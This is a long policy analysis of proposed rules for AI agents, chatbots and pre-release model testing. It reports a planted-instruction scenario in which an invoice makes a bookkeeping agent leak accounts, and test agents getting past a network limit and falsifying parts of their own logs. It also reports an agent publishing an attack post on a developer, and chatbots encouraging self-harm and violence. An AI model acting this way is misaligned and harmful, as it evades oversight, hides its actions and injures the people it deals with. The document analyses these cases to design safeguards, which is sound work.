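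The list should be short. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the access its job requires. The bookkeeping agent needs to read the folder where invoices arrive and prepare payments, but not to read the rest of the baker's email or raise its own payment limit. It should also have its own login, so the bank can tell the agent from the baker and she can cancel its access without losing hers. Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, advises companies to start by listing the agents, credentials and network access they already have. Many will probably find permissions that somebody granted for a trial and forgot.

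Network access matters most when an agent can see private data, reads text written by strangers and can send messages out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If a bakery's bookkeeping agent reads an invoice in which a stranger has planted an instruction, it may send the bakery's accounts to the stranger. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this. The agent has to read both invoices and accounts, so the practical remedy is to let it contact only the bank and the accounting program. The deployer must also secure those connections, since limiting OpenAI's test agents to a single permitted connection did not contain them.

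Spending caps are cruder but often more dependable, because the bank can enforce them without trusting the agent. With a cap of €500 per payment and €2,000 per day, a swindler who takes over the agent on Monday morning can steal at most €2,000 before the baker checks her account that evening. Caps can also apply to actions other than payments. An OpenClaw user reported that an agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). A limit of 20 messages an hour would have made that a small nuisance. But caps can't prevent harm done by a single action, such as publishing a password.

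### Acts that need a person's approval

The usual safeguard for acts that nobody can undo is a person's approval. Chinese guidelines of May 2026, translated by Geopolitechs, call for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, those the agent may take once the user authorises them, and those it may take alone. The user keeps the final say over all three. The guidelines don't specify which decisions belong in each category. A statute could at least name the obvious candidates for approval: paying a new payee, deleting data that has no backup, publishing something, and changing the agent's own permissions. Each approval should cover one exact action. If a baker approves a payment of €340 to a flour mill, the software should not accept that approval for any other amount or account.

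People who have to approve an agent's requests soon do it by habit. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The person reviewing them will see a harmful request about once every five days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones. Spending ten seconds on each request takes more than half an hour a day, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end of the first week.

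Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a voluntary guide from January 2026, recognises this problem. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular checks that this oversight still works. The best remedy is to ask for approval less often. Small payments to known suppliers could go through automatically, and the bank could hold larger ones for an hour so that the baker can cancel them. A regulator could also test the approvers. Airports project fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether security staff notice. Similarly, a bank could add fake harmful requests to the queue and count how many its staff approve.

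### Identity, logs and revocation

When an agent contacts a website, the site's owner needs to know which agent it is and who is responsible for it. The agent can present a digital credential that states what it may do and is signed by an organisation that has checked the agent's operator. Browsers already check the identity of websites in a similar way. Knowing which model an agent runs on is much less useful, because thousands of unrelated agents may run on the same model.

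A log should record each action, when it happened, which permission covered it and who approved it. Warner's AI AGENT Act would require such records from some agents. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, supports the aim but doubts that the technology is ready. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), she points out that nobody can yet get a reliable account of why an agent acted, and that when several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to any one of them. These problems are a good reason not to require explanations by statute, but a weaker objection to requiring a plain list of actions, which the agent software can write automatically. The agent must not be able to edit the list, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records.

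Revocation means cancelling the agent's credential. If the credential lasts a year and a website rarely checks whether it is still valid, the agent can keep working there long after its operator has cancelled the credential. Credentials that expire after an hour limit this delay to an hour. Revocation should also cancel tasks the agent has scheduled and stop any agents it has started.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

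The Stop Rogue AI Act deals mainly with identity, logs and revocation. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the bill in September 2026. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, a year after enactment to publish standards for organisations that deploy agents.

Under the standards summarised in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Congressman Gottheimer's office, 2026), each organisation would keep a continuous inventory of the agents on its systems and verify who built and operates each one, without relying on the vendor's word. It would monitor running agents for planted instructions, data theft and behaviour outside approved limits, and be able to allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time. Sabin reported that the standards should also cover tamper-proof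 logs.

The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies would have to apply them, with help from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The bill's effect on contractors is less clear. According to Gottheimer's office, it requires contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, while Sabin wrote that it would "push for" contractors bidding for new deals to meet the standards. Any bill modelled on this one should state whether contracts must include the standards, because agencies can't enforce standards that contractors are only encouraged to meet.

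The inventory would be useful because an employee can start an agent without telling the people responsible for security. Verified identity would help against intruders, because a network could block any agent that lacked it. A company that meets the standards for its government work may also find it cheaper to apply them everywhere. But the bill deals with agents on an organisation's own systems, so no inventory would include an agent that a hobbyist runs at home. The standards would also take time. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, and if Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, NIST's standards would not be due until the spring of 2028.

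Some of the bill's supporters would profit from it. GoDaddy sells domain names, Palo Alto Networks sells security monitoring, and Infoblox sells products for managing and securing the domain name system, the internet's address book. Infoblox praised the bill for promoting standards built on that system. Those standards may well be the right technical choice, since the system already exists and any vendor can use it. But NIST will need industry's expertise, and a company that sells live monitoring has a financial reason to recommend it even for a firm with two harmless agents. NIST could guard against this by publishing who proposed each requirement, consulting small deployers, and checking whether a firm can comply using free software.

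### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act is mainly about competition. Warner circulated a draft on 29 June and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Under the June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Warner's office, 2026), online platforms with more than 50 million American customers would have to let users appoint an agent to shop, post or change settings for them. An Amazon customer could choose an outside company's agent, and Amazon could not block that agent to favour its own.

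In exchange for this access, whoever provides the agent would have to register with the FTC, which could later remove it from the register. The agent would have to protect the user's data, avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It would also have to keep real-time records for the user. It could not pass its authority to another agent without the user's specific permission, and the second agent would then owe the same duties. No contract could waive any of these requirements. When setting fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

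The rule on passing authority along is worth copying into any law on agents, because restricting an agent's permissions achieves little if it can hand them to a less restricted agent. The separate entrance for agents is also useful, because a platform can set security standards there and refuse agents that fail them. The platform would have to report each refusal to the FTC and allow time to fix the problem, and the provider could appeal. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and look to the platform like the user.

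The draft's duties of care forbid reasonably foreseeable harm only "to the user", so they would not have protected Scott Shambaugh, who was not MJ Rathbun's user. The draft is also poorly suited to home-made agents. It counts people who run an agent for themselves as providers, so a hobbyist who wanted to use the new interfaces would have to register with the FTC and would then owe himself a duty of loyalty.

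Independent bodies could certify agents, which would then be presumed to comply. The draft excludes any certifier that is owned by an agent provider or platform, or earns most of its revenue from one. A certifier with ten customers, each paying a tenth of its income, would still qualify, even though it would risk losing a tenth of its income by failing any customer's agent. Under a stricter rule, the FTC would assign certifiers to providers so that providers could not choose a lenient one.

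### What governments did about OpenClaw

Governments had to deal with OpenClaw months before either bill existed. In China, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen on a Friday in March to have the program installed on their laptops, according to Fortune (2026).

That month, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. The notices varied in strictness, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star and based on unnamed sources. Some staff could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network, and one source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required prior approval. China's cybersecurity emergency centre also issued a public warning, according to heise online's *AI bot hype in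 China*.

China's industry ministry published guidelines for other OpenClaw users through the database of software flaws it runs. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* lists the main ones. Users should run the latest official version, grant it minimum permissions and limit its exposure to the internet. They should not deploy it with administrator accounts, install add-ons that ask for passwords or switch off the logs. The guidelines also warn against connecting messaging apps, which could let the agent read, change and delete files. Thailand's cybersecurity centre passed on similar advice in ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users*. It also recommended turning off automatic updates for add-ons, because an attacker who takes over an add-on can use an update to deliver malicious code.

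Local governments were paying people to build on the same software. Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan, about $289,000, for OpenClaw applications. A government can reasonably keep an agent out of a state bank while encouraging start-ups to use it. But the subsidies gave companies a reason to hurry, while the security advice relied on each user to configure the program carefully.

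In South Korea, private companies acted first. In February the internet firms Naver, Kakao and Karrot restricted their employees' use of OpenClaw at work.

An employer can fairly easily enforce a ban on its own devices, so a ban is a sensible emergency measure. But a ban that names one product soon goes out of date. OpenClaw had already been called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and the Chinese company MiniMax had launched its own version, MaxClaw. A lasting rule would describe what the software can do, such as read private files and send messages without approval.

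China has since moved towards more general rules. The May guidelines, from three government bodies including the internet regulator, call for registration with the authorities, testing and product recalls for agents in sensitive sectors. For agents used in office work and entertainment, they would rely mostly on self-assessment and industry rules. They also propose a platform where agents would register their identities and abilities. In June China announced its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives them "digital ID cards" (Cao 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). More rules touching on agents followed in July.

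In November, 20 organisations signed a voluntary convention on agents. A research institute under the industry ministry led the group, which included Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the convention's eight aims, which range from stronger security to faster deployment of agents in industry. The companies that wrote these promises also sell the agents, so China has a similar problem with vendors.

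### Permission limits for a coding agent

A cautious operator could have set the limits below for MJ Rathbun, an agent whose main job was fixing bugs in public software projects. The last column estimates how each limit would have affected the post attacking Shambaugh.

| Subject | Limit | Effect on the post |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read public code, edit copies, run tests, propose changes; no blog or social media | Would have blocked it |
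| Account | One GitHub account; write access only to copies of listed projects | Would have blocked the blog, which GitHub hosted |
| Network | GitHub and official sources of software packages only | None on publication; less material about Shambaugh |
| Approval | A person reads any text for the public before it appears | Would have blocked it if the operator read it and objected |
| Caps | Three proposed changes a day; stop after eight hours without a message from the operator | Probably none; one post takes minutes |
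| Identity | Account marked as an agent; GitHub can contact the operator | None directly; might have made the operator more careful |
| Log | Agent software records every action and instruction; the agent can't edit the record | None, but would show who wrote the post |
| Revocation | Operator or GitHub can stop the agent at once | Too late for the post; could have ended the six days that followed |

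The limit on the account is easy to get wrong. GitHub can publish websites from files stored in an account, so an agent that is banned from using blogging tools could still publish a blog if the operator lets it write to any of its own files on GitHub. Even with every limit in the table, the agent could have put a shorter attack in the description of a proposed code change, unless the operator read that text too.

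MJ Rathbun's operator wanted the agent to blog and answer people without asking first, and so would not have chosen the limits most likely to work. Even if the agent wrote the 1,100-word post unprompted, an approval step would have helped only if the operator had read the post before approving it. A log would at least have let a court decide whether the operator was behind the post.

### Operators who don't want limits

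A law can reach hobbyists through the software they use and the sites their agents visit, since it can't rely on them to restrict themselves and inspectors can't visit every home computer. It could require distributors to ship agent software that, by default, requires approval before publishing, keeps a log the agent can't change, and lets only a person edit the instruction file. Anyone can alter free software, but many people never change the default settings, and someone who deliberately removes a safeguard will find it harder to call the result an accident.

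Websites can do more because they control the accounts. GitHub's terms already require a human to set up each automated account and take responsibility for what it does. GitHub could check that this person exists and answers messages, and limit how much a new agent can post. Small sites can't afford such checks, so the duty should fall on large platforms.

Identity rules also put anonymous speech at risk. A whistleblower or dissident may have good reason to publish anonymously through an agent. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a state ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Officials might be tempted to misuse a government register of everyone who runs an agent. Goodman worries that the AI AGENT Act's registration requirement may assume a more independent FTC than now exists, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president can fire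 the commissioners of independent agencies. The concern is greater in China, where the government that plans to register agents also censors the internet.

Identity checks should therefore be stricter for agents with more authority. An agent that spends money or enters other people's accounts should have a verified operator. An agent that only publishes text could carry a label identifying it as an agent, while the site keeps a way to reach its operator and reveals the operator's name only under a court order. Under that rule, MJ Rathbun's operator could have stayed anonymous to the public, and Shambaugh could have asked a judge for the name.

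## Protecting people who talk to chatbots

Permission limits do not protect people harmed by the conversation itself, and many legislators want separate rules for chatbots. In the first seven months of 2026, American state legislators introduced about 100 bills on chatbots, and 16 became law, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). The deaths of several young users prompted much of this legislation.

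### The Character.AI cases

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, many of them created by other users. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of talking to one of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that the company knew its service was dangerous for children. She also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. Both companies denied liability. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the suit go ahead, but judges assume the allegations are true at that stage.

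Other families also sued, including one whose 13-year-old daughter died in Colorado within a year of starting to use chatbots, as McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to those deaths.

State governments brought their own cases. In January Kentucky accused Character.AI of using addictive design to hook minors. In May Pennsylvania sued over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". Both claims are allegations. Pennsylvania's should be easier to prove, because the state needs only a record of what the chatbot wrote, not evidence of how it affected users.

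Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors in 2025. The company, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says that user data will move with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. American bankruptcy law generally pauses private lawsuits, so any family that had not settled may have to compete with other creditors for what is left.

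### Cases involving other chatbots

The parents of a 16-year-old told a Senate committee in 2025 that ChatGPT had coached their son into suicide, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*. They have sued OpenAI, which denies causing his death. Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, claiming that the company's marketing led ordinary consumers to believe ChatGPT had clinical expertise.

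Some cases concern violence against others. A suit filed in Texas in December 2024 alleged that after a 17-year-old complained about his parents limiting his screen time, a Character.AI chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. In Britain, a criminal court examined messages between Jaswant Singh Chail and a companion on the app Replika. Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told the companion about his plan, and it had encouraged him. Because Chail was also psychotic at the time, the messages don't prove that this encouragement caused the attack.

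### What the evidence supports

JCOTS finds that chatbot use correlates with emotional dependence, delusions and self-harm, but finds little evidence that particular design features generally cause harm. People may turn to companion chatbots because they are already lonely or depressed. Heavy use and illness would then occur together even if the chatbots had no effect or helped a little.

The most detailed study of harmful conversations analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had caused them severe psychological harm. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. These percentages can't be applied to ordinary users, because the researchers chose people who reported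 harm. But they show that products on sale could respond this way, which a safety test would check for.

Other researchers posed as adolescents in crisis to test 25 chatbots. General assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and companion chatbots only 22.2%. No real teenagers took part, so the experiment measured the quality of the answers and not their effects. A third study randomly assigned 3,000 people to different groups, and those who received uncritical affirmation from an AI found later conversations with people more of an effort. Random assignment makes a causal conclusion more credible, but this effect is much less serious than suicide.

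Small studies have found that chatbots reduced loneliness, depression and anxiety over days or weeks. In one study of chatbots trained to treat mental illness, symptoms improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three months.

JCOTS recommends legislation anyway, because some users have suffered extreme harm and the companies hold much of the data that would settle the question. These are good reasons to require companies to release data and to adopt safeguards that are cheap and easy to reverse, but weaker reasons to ban a whole product.

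### Four sets of rules

The two leading Senate bills differ on minors' access to chatbots. Senator Hawley's GUARD Act (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, 2026) would bar minors from companion chatbots. The CHATBOT Act (U.S. Senate, *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act*, 2026), introduced by Senators Cruz, Schatz, Curtis and Schiff, would let minors use chatbots under their parents' control.

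California already has a chatbot law, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups wrote a model bill for states to adopt. Its latest version is the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026).

| | Who must comply | Main duties | Enforcement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
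| GUARD Act | Anyone offering consumers a chatbot; age checks and the ban on minors apply only to companions | Disclose that the chatbot is a machine; verify ages; keep out under-18s | US attorney general; state attorneys general can seek court orders | Approved by the Senate Judiciary Committee, 22–0, on 30 April; no known floor vote |
| CHATBOT Act | Services whose primary function is a chatbot | Family accounts for under-13s; parental consent for ages 13 to 17; no targeted advertising to minors | FTC and state attorneys general | Approved by the Senate Commerce Committee, with amendments, on 5 August; no known floor vote |
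| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots used in California | Disclosure; a suicide protocol; break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors | Injured users can sue | In force since January |
| EPIC's model bill | Companies that offer chatbots | Limits on using chats for advertising, profiling and training; no false claims of professional qualifications | Sets liability for injuries; each state adds local details | Introduced in several states and in Congress |

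The GUARD Act would also impose criminal fines of up to $250,000 on anyone who makes a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexual conduct or urges them towards suicide or violence. These offences would cover all chatbots, including general assistants. The Act would leave in place any state law that protects users at least as well as it does.

Garcia and other parents urged senators to pass the GUARD Act and criticised proposals that put most of the burden on families, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*. OpenAI supports the CHATBOT Act. Both bills will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them by then. The House passed its own children's package in June, but its differences with the Senate leave the outcome unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package,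 but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026).

### What each safeguard can do

Telling users they are talking to a machine is easy, but it probably wouldn't have saved Garcia's son, since Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. People can become attached to something they know is artificial. A ban on chatbots posing as doctors or therapists is more useful, because someone who believes the claim may put off getting real help.

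Age checks vary in strictness. Any child can get past one that only asks for a birth date. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour, and the GUARD Act would require stronger proof, such as an ID or an age-verified app-store account. Some estimates will mistake minors for adults, and others adults for minors. Suppose a service has 10 million users, a tenth of them minors, and its system recognises 90% of minors but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would miss 100,000 minors and restrict 450,000 adults, who would then have to prove their age. Such mistakes do much less harm if users judged to be minors get a restricted but still useful version than if they are banned.

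Protocols for suicidal users have to work for very large numbers of people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 1.2 billion users, that would be 1.8 million people a week. One Virginia bill would have required operators to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours when a user showed signs of a mental health crisis. Emergency services couldn't handle that many calls, and users who expected a visit from the police might stop confiding in anyone. It would be better to refer most people to a crisis line and have trained staff review the conversations that suggest immediate danger.

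The amended CHATBOT Act would require such referrals for minors, and a message to the parent if the child has a family account (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many referrals they make. That count won't include suicidal users the system missed. Regulators could test for such misses by simulating crises, including some that begin hours into a conversation, because safeguards can fail in long exchanges.

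Design rules deal with features that keep people talking, such as flattery, reward points, and messages that make users feel guilty for leaving. SB 243 requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours, but a teenager who chats for two and a half hours before school and again afterward might never see one. JCOTS suggests a reminder every two hours for all users, along with a summary of their use and an easy way to leave. Inspectors can check for an exit button or a reward scheme in minutes. JCOTS's proposal to limit flattery by default is much harder to enforce, because regulators would first have to agree on how to measure flattery. Some features also help people. For example, a follow-up question can prolong an unhealthy conversation, but it can also help a student understand homework.

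The sale of Character.AI shows why these laws should cover data protection. Users tell companion chatbots things they would tell few people, and a bankrupt company's records are an asset that its creditors want sold. EPIC's bill would forbid companies to train chatbots on minors' conversations and would require consent to train on adults' conversations. A legislature could also require companies to delete intimate chats before any sale, unless the user agrees to transfer them.

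### Objections and replies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that the GUARD Act's age checks are tied to people's real identities. Millions of Americans lack a current ID or an account at a major bank, and others will stop using a service to protect their privacy. The bill limits the data companies may collect and bars them from sharing it. An app store could also check a user's age once for many services. Those provisions reduce the risk of a leak, but they don't help an adult who has no documents.

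The CHATBOT Act as introduced expressly does not require age checks, although Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* describes age verification as a precondition for access. The bill does hold a company responsible if a reasonable person would have known that a user was a minor, so a cautious company may check everyone's age anyway.

Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to Congress prescribing how parents supervise teenagers. The bill would give parents with a family account a full record of their child's conversations. If a teenager asked a chatbot about violence at home, the violent parent could read the conversation. Alerts about serious danger, sent to a counsellor when a parent may be the cause, would protect such a child better than a full record.

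American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech that the First Amendment protects. The judge in Garcia's case declined at that stage to hold that it did. Users may also have a right to receive the output. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation, not causation. The evidence on companions has the same weakness. In 2025, however, the Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. Rules on sexual content therefore have firmer legal support than a ban on companions for all minors. JCOTS recommends regulating design features instead of content, which may also reduce the legal risk.

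Restrictions could take help away from isolated people. EFF gives the example of a teenager who practises social interaction with a chatbot. In one survey, nearly 40% of teenage companion users said they had applied skills practised with an AI in real relationships. The GUARD Act would still leave general assistants open to minors, and those handled simulated crises much better than companions did. But on the day it took effect, the Act would freeze every companion account, including adults' accounts, until the user proved they were an adult. Some users grieve even when an update only changes their companion. A law that closes accounts should at least require notice to users and referral to human support.

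*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) favors parental controls and targeted safeguards over bans and age verification. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies. Parental controls are less intrusive than bans or age verification, but parents have to manage different settings on each product, and the children at greatest risk may have parents who never open those settings.

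### Banning one use

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, in force since 2 December 2026, avoids many of these difficulties. The person in the image is usually not the user, so age checks and reminders to take a break would not protect her. Regulators also don't need to prove an average psychological effect, because making the image is itself a violation. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

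A legislature could treat fake therapists and sexual role-play with minors the same way. The GUARD Act's offence on sexual content comes close, but prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew about the problem or recklessly ignored it. The EU ban also requires reasonable safeguards, so a provider gains less by not looking for problems. This approach doesn't suit emotional dependence, which can build up over months of messages that are each harmless.

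### General assistants and companion rules

Most people who confide in a chatbot don't use a companion app. In a 2025 Pew survey of American teenagers, 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who turned to AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship.

Legal definitions can easily leave out some chatbots. California's SB 243 covers a chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which seems to describe ChatGPT. But an analysis prepared for the state's legislators contrasted general models such as ChatGPT with companion products, and the law's exemptions may exclude mainstream assistants. Legislators added exemptions for smart speakers and video games at the industry's request, and many advocacy groups then withdrew their support. McQue reports that technology companies are still seeking wording that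 would exempt some of their key products.

The GUARD Act's definition of a companion includes chatbots that simulate emotional interaction and engage with a user's "emotional disclosures". ChatGPT arguably does this whenever a user confides in it, but OpenAI could say that a sympathetic answer isn't enough to meet the definition. If OpenAI is right, the Act's age checks wouldn't apply even to a sixteen-year-old who discusses suicide with ChatGPT every night. The CHATBOT Act clearly covers ChatGPT, but as introduced it may not cover the chatbots inside Instagram or Snapchat, because chatting with an AI isn't those apps' primary function.

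JCOTS proposes to cover every chatbot except those that pass a risk assessment or have built-in limits, such as a three-hour cap on conversations or no memory of earlier ones. A shop's help-desk chatbot could easily qualify for an exemption, but a general assistant that remembers its users could not gain one through its marketing. The three-hour cap alone shouldn't be enough, since a suicidal user can have a disastrous conversation in far less time.

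## Requiring tests and audits before release

The rules on accounts, agents and chatbots mostly apply to models that people are already using. Several 2026 proposals would have someone examine the most capable models before outsiders can use them. Examining models before release suits dangers that lie in the model itself, such as an ability to design a biological weapon. It matters most for open-weight models, which no one can recall once they are released.

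### Testing, auditing, licensing and prohibition

Tests, audits, licensing and prohibition are different kinds of rules, though politicians use the words loosely. A test tries out the model, for example by asking it to break into a practice network. An audit examines the company, including its records, its controls and whether its staff follow its published policies. A company with weak policies can pass an audit and still have a dangerous model. Licensing makes release illegal until an authority approves it, as with new medicines. A prohibition makes the model illegal regardless of any test or audit results.

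Lawmakers who want to require tests must first decide which models need them. If the rule is based on the computing power used in training, a developer knows before training starts whether a model is covered, but if it is based on the model's abilities, the developer may have to test the model to find out.

The statute must also name the dangers that tests should cover. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Testers can at least try to measure these in a laboratory. A bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal adds the "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. No test before release can measure that erosion, because it depends on what employers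 and governments later do with the model.

The remaining choices are who does the testing, what the testers may see, and what happens if the result is bad. The proposals differ most on the last point.

### Two bills for government tests

Senator Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 21 July. It covers any model that performs at a high level, or could be modified to do so, on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A new board at NIST would work out how to measure that performance. At least 21 days before release, the developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, access to the model, including its weights. Companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could use a secure facility to see how the model affects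 their systems.

The NSA would then send the developer guidance, which the developer could ignore. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that the bill does not require developers to delay release until testing is finished, or specify what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days. A developer that refused access would have seven days to withdraw the model and comply, and would otherwise face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. That minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford. The other Warner bill, which Cruz blocked in September, was stronger because its board could have set enforceable standards.

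Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would have the Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, test models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would give each developer a report on the risks it found, and within 360 days it would recommend to Congress a permanent system, which might include licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would mainly gather evidence, which is useful, but in the meantime developers could still sell a model that failed every test.

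### Audits by private firms

The FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July, would rely on private auditors. Under the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), a developer of models above 10²⁶ operations would need a yearly audit if, over three years, it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. Developers that had spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion would also need a second firm, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough. That firm would report at least every six months, to the department and the developer at the same time.

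The second audit fills a gap in California's SB 53, which lets developers set their own standards. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks. But the auditors would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a developer expects its model to cure several diseases, almost any risk might seem acceptable, and the people exposed to it would have no say. A stated limit on the probability of disaster would be harder to dispute, though that probability is hard to measure.

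Another weakness, which is easy to fix, is that the department could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, so the regulator will need to be able to lower the threshold as well.

Neither audit is required before release. The developer would release the model without waiting for anyone's approval and publish a report on its risks at the same time. A licensed auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order.

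Illinois has already passed an audit law, SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits are due to begin in 2028, but the law may not last that long. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 315 among the state laws that the FRONTIER Act would override.

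Auditors, like the AI AGENT Act's certifiers, want to be hired again. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The FRONTIER Act would forbid developers from tying a compliance auditor's pay to the audit's result. Licensed auditors would also lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Anthropic has suggested a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies, to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

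### Amodei's plan and the Sanders–Casar ban

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes risk assessments, outside tests and audits, and a government power to block risky training. It also proposes evaluators working inside the laboratories, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and control over how fast the most advanced AI is developed. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

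On 3 September, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The difficulty is defining superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) summarizes a bill that would cover any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Models already on sale arguably do that. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence more narrowly, as a system that also works independently for long periods and could change itself in ways that escape human control. A criminal law must be at least that precise, because a developer must be able to tell beforehand what would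 send its staff to prison.

| Proposal | What it covers | Who examines | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | Models capable of seriously dangerous tasks | NSA | Guidance the developer can ignore |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy | A report to the developer; advice to Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above thresholds for computing, spending and revenue | Private auditors, licensed for the largest developers | Recommended corrections; referral if the danger is imminent |
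| Amodei | Frontier developers | Outside testers and evaluators inside laboratories | Government can block risky training |
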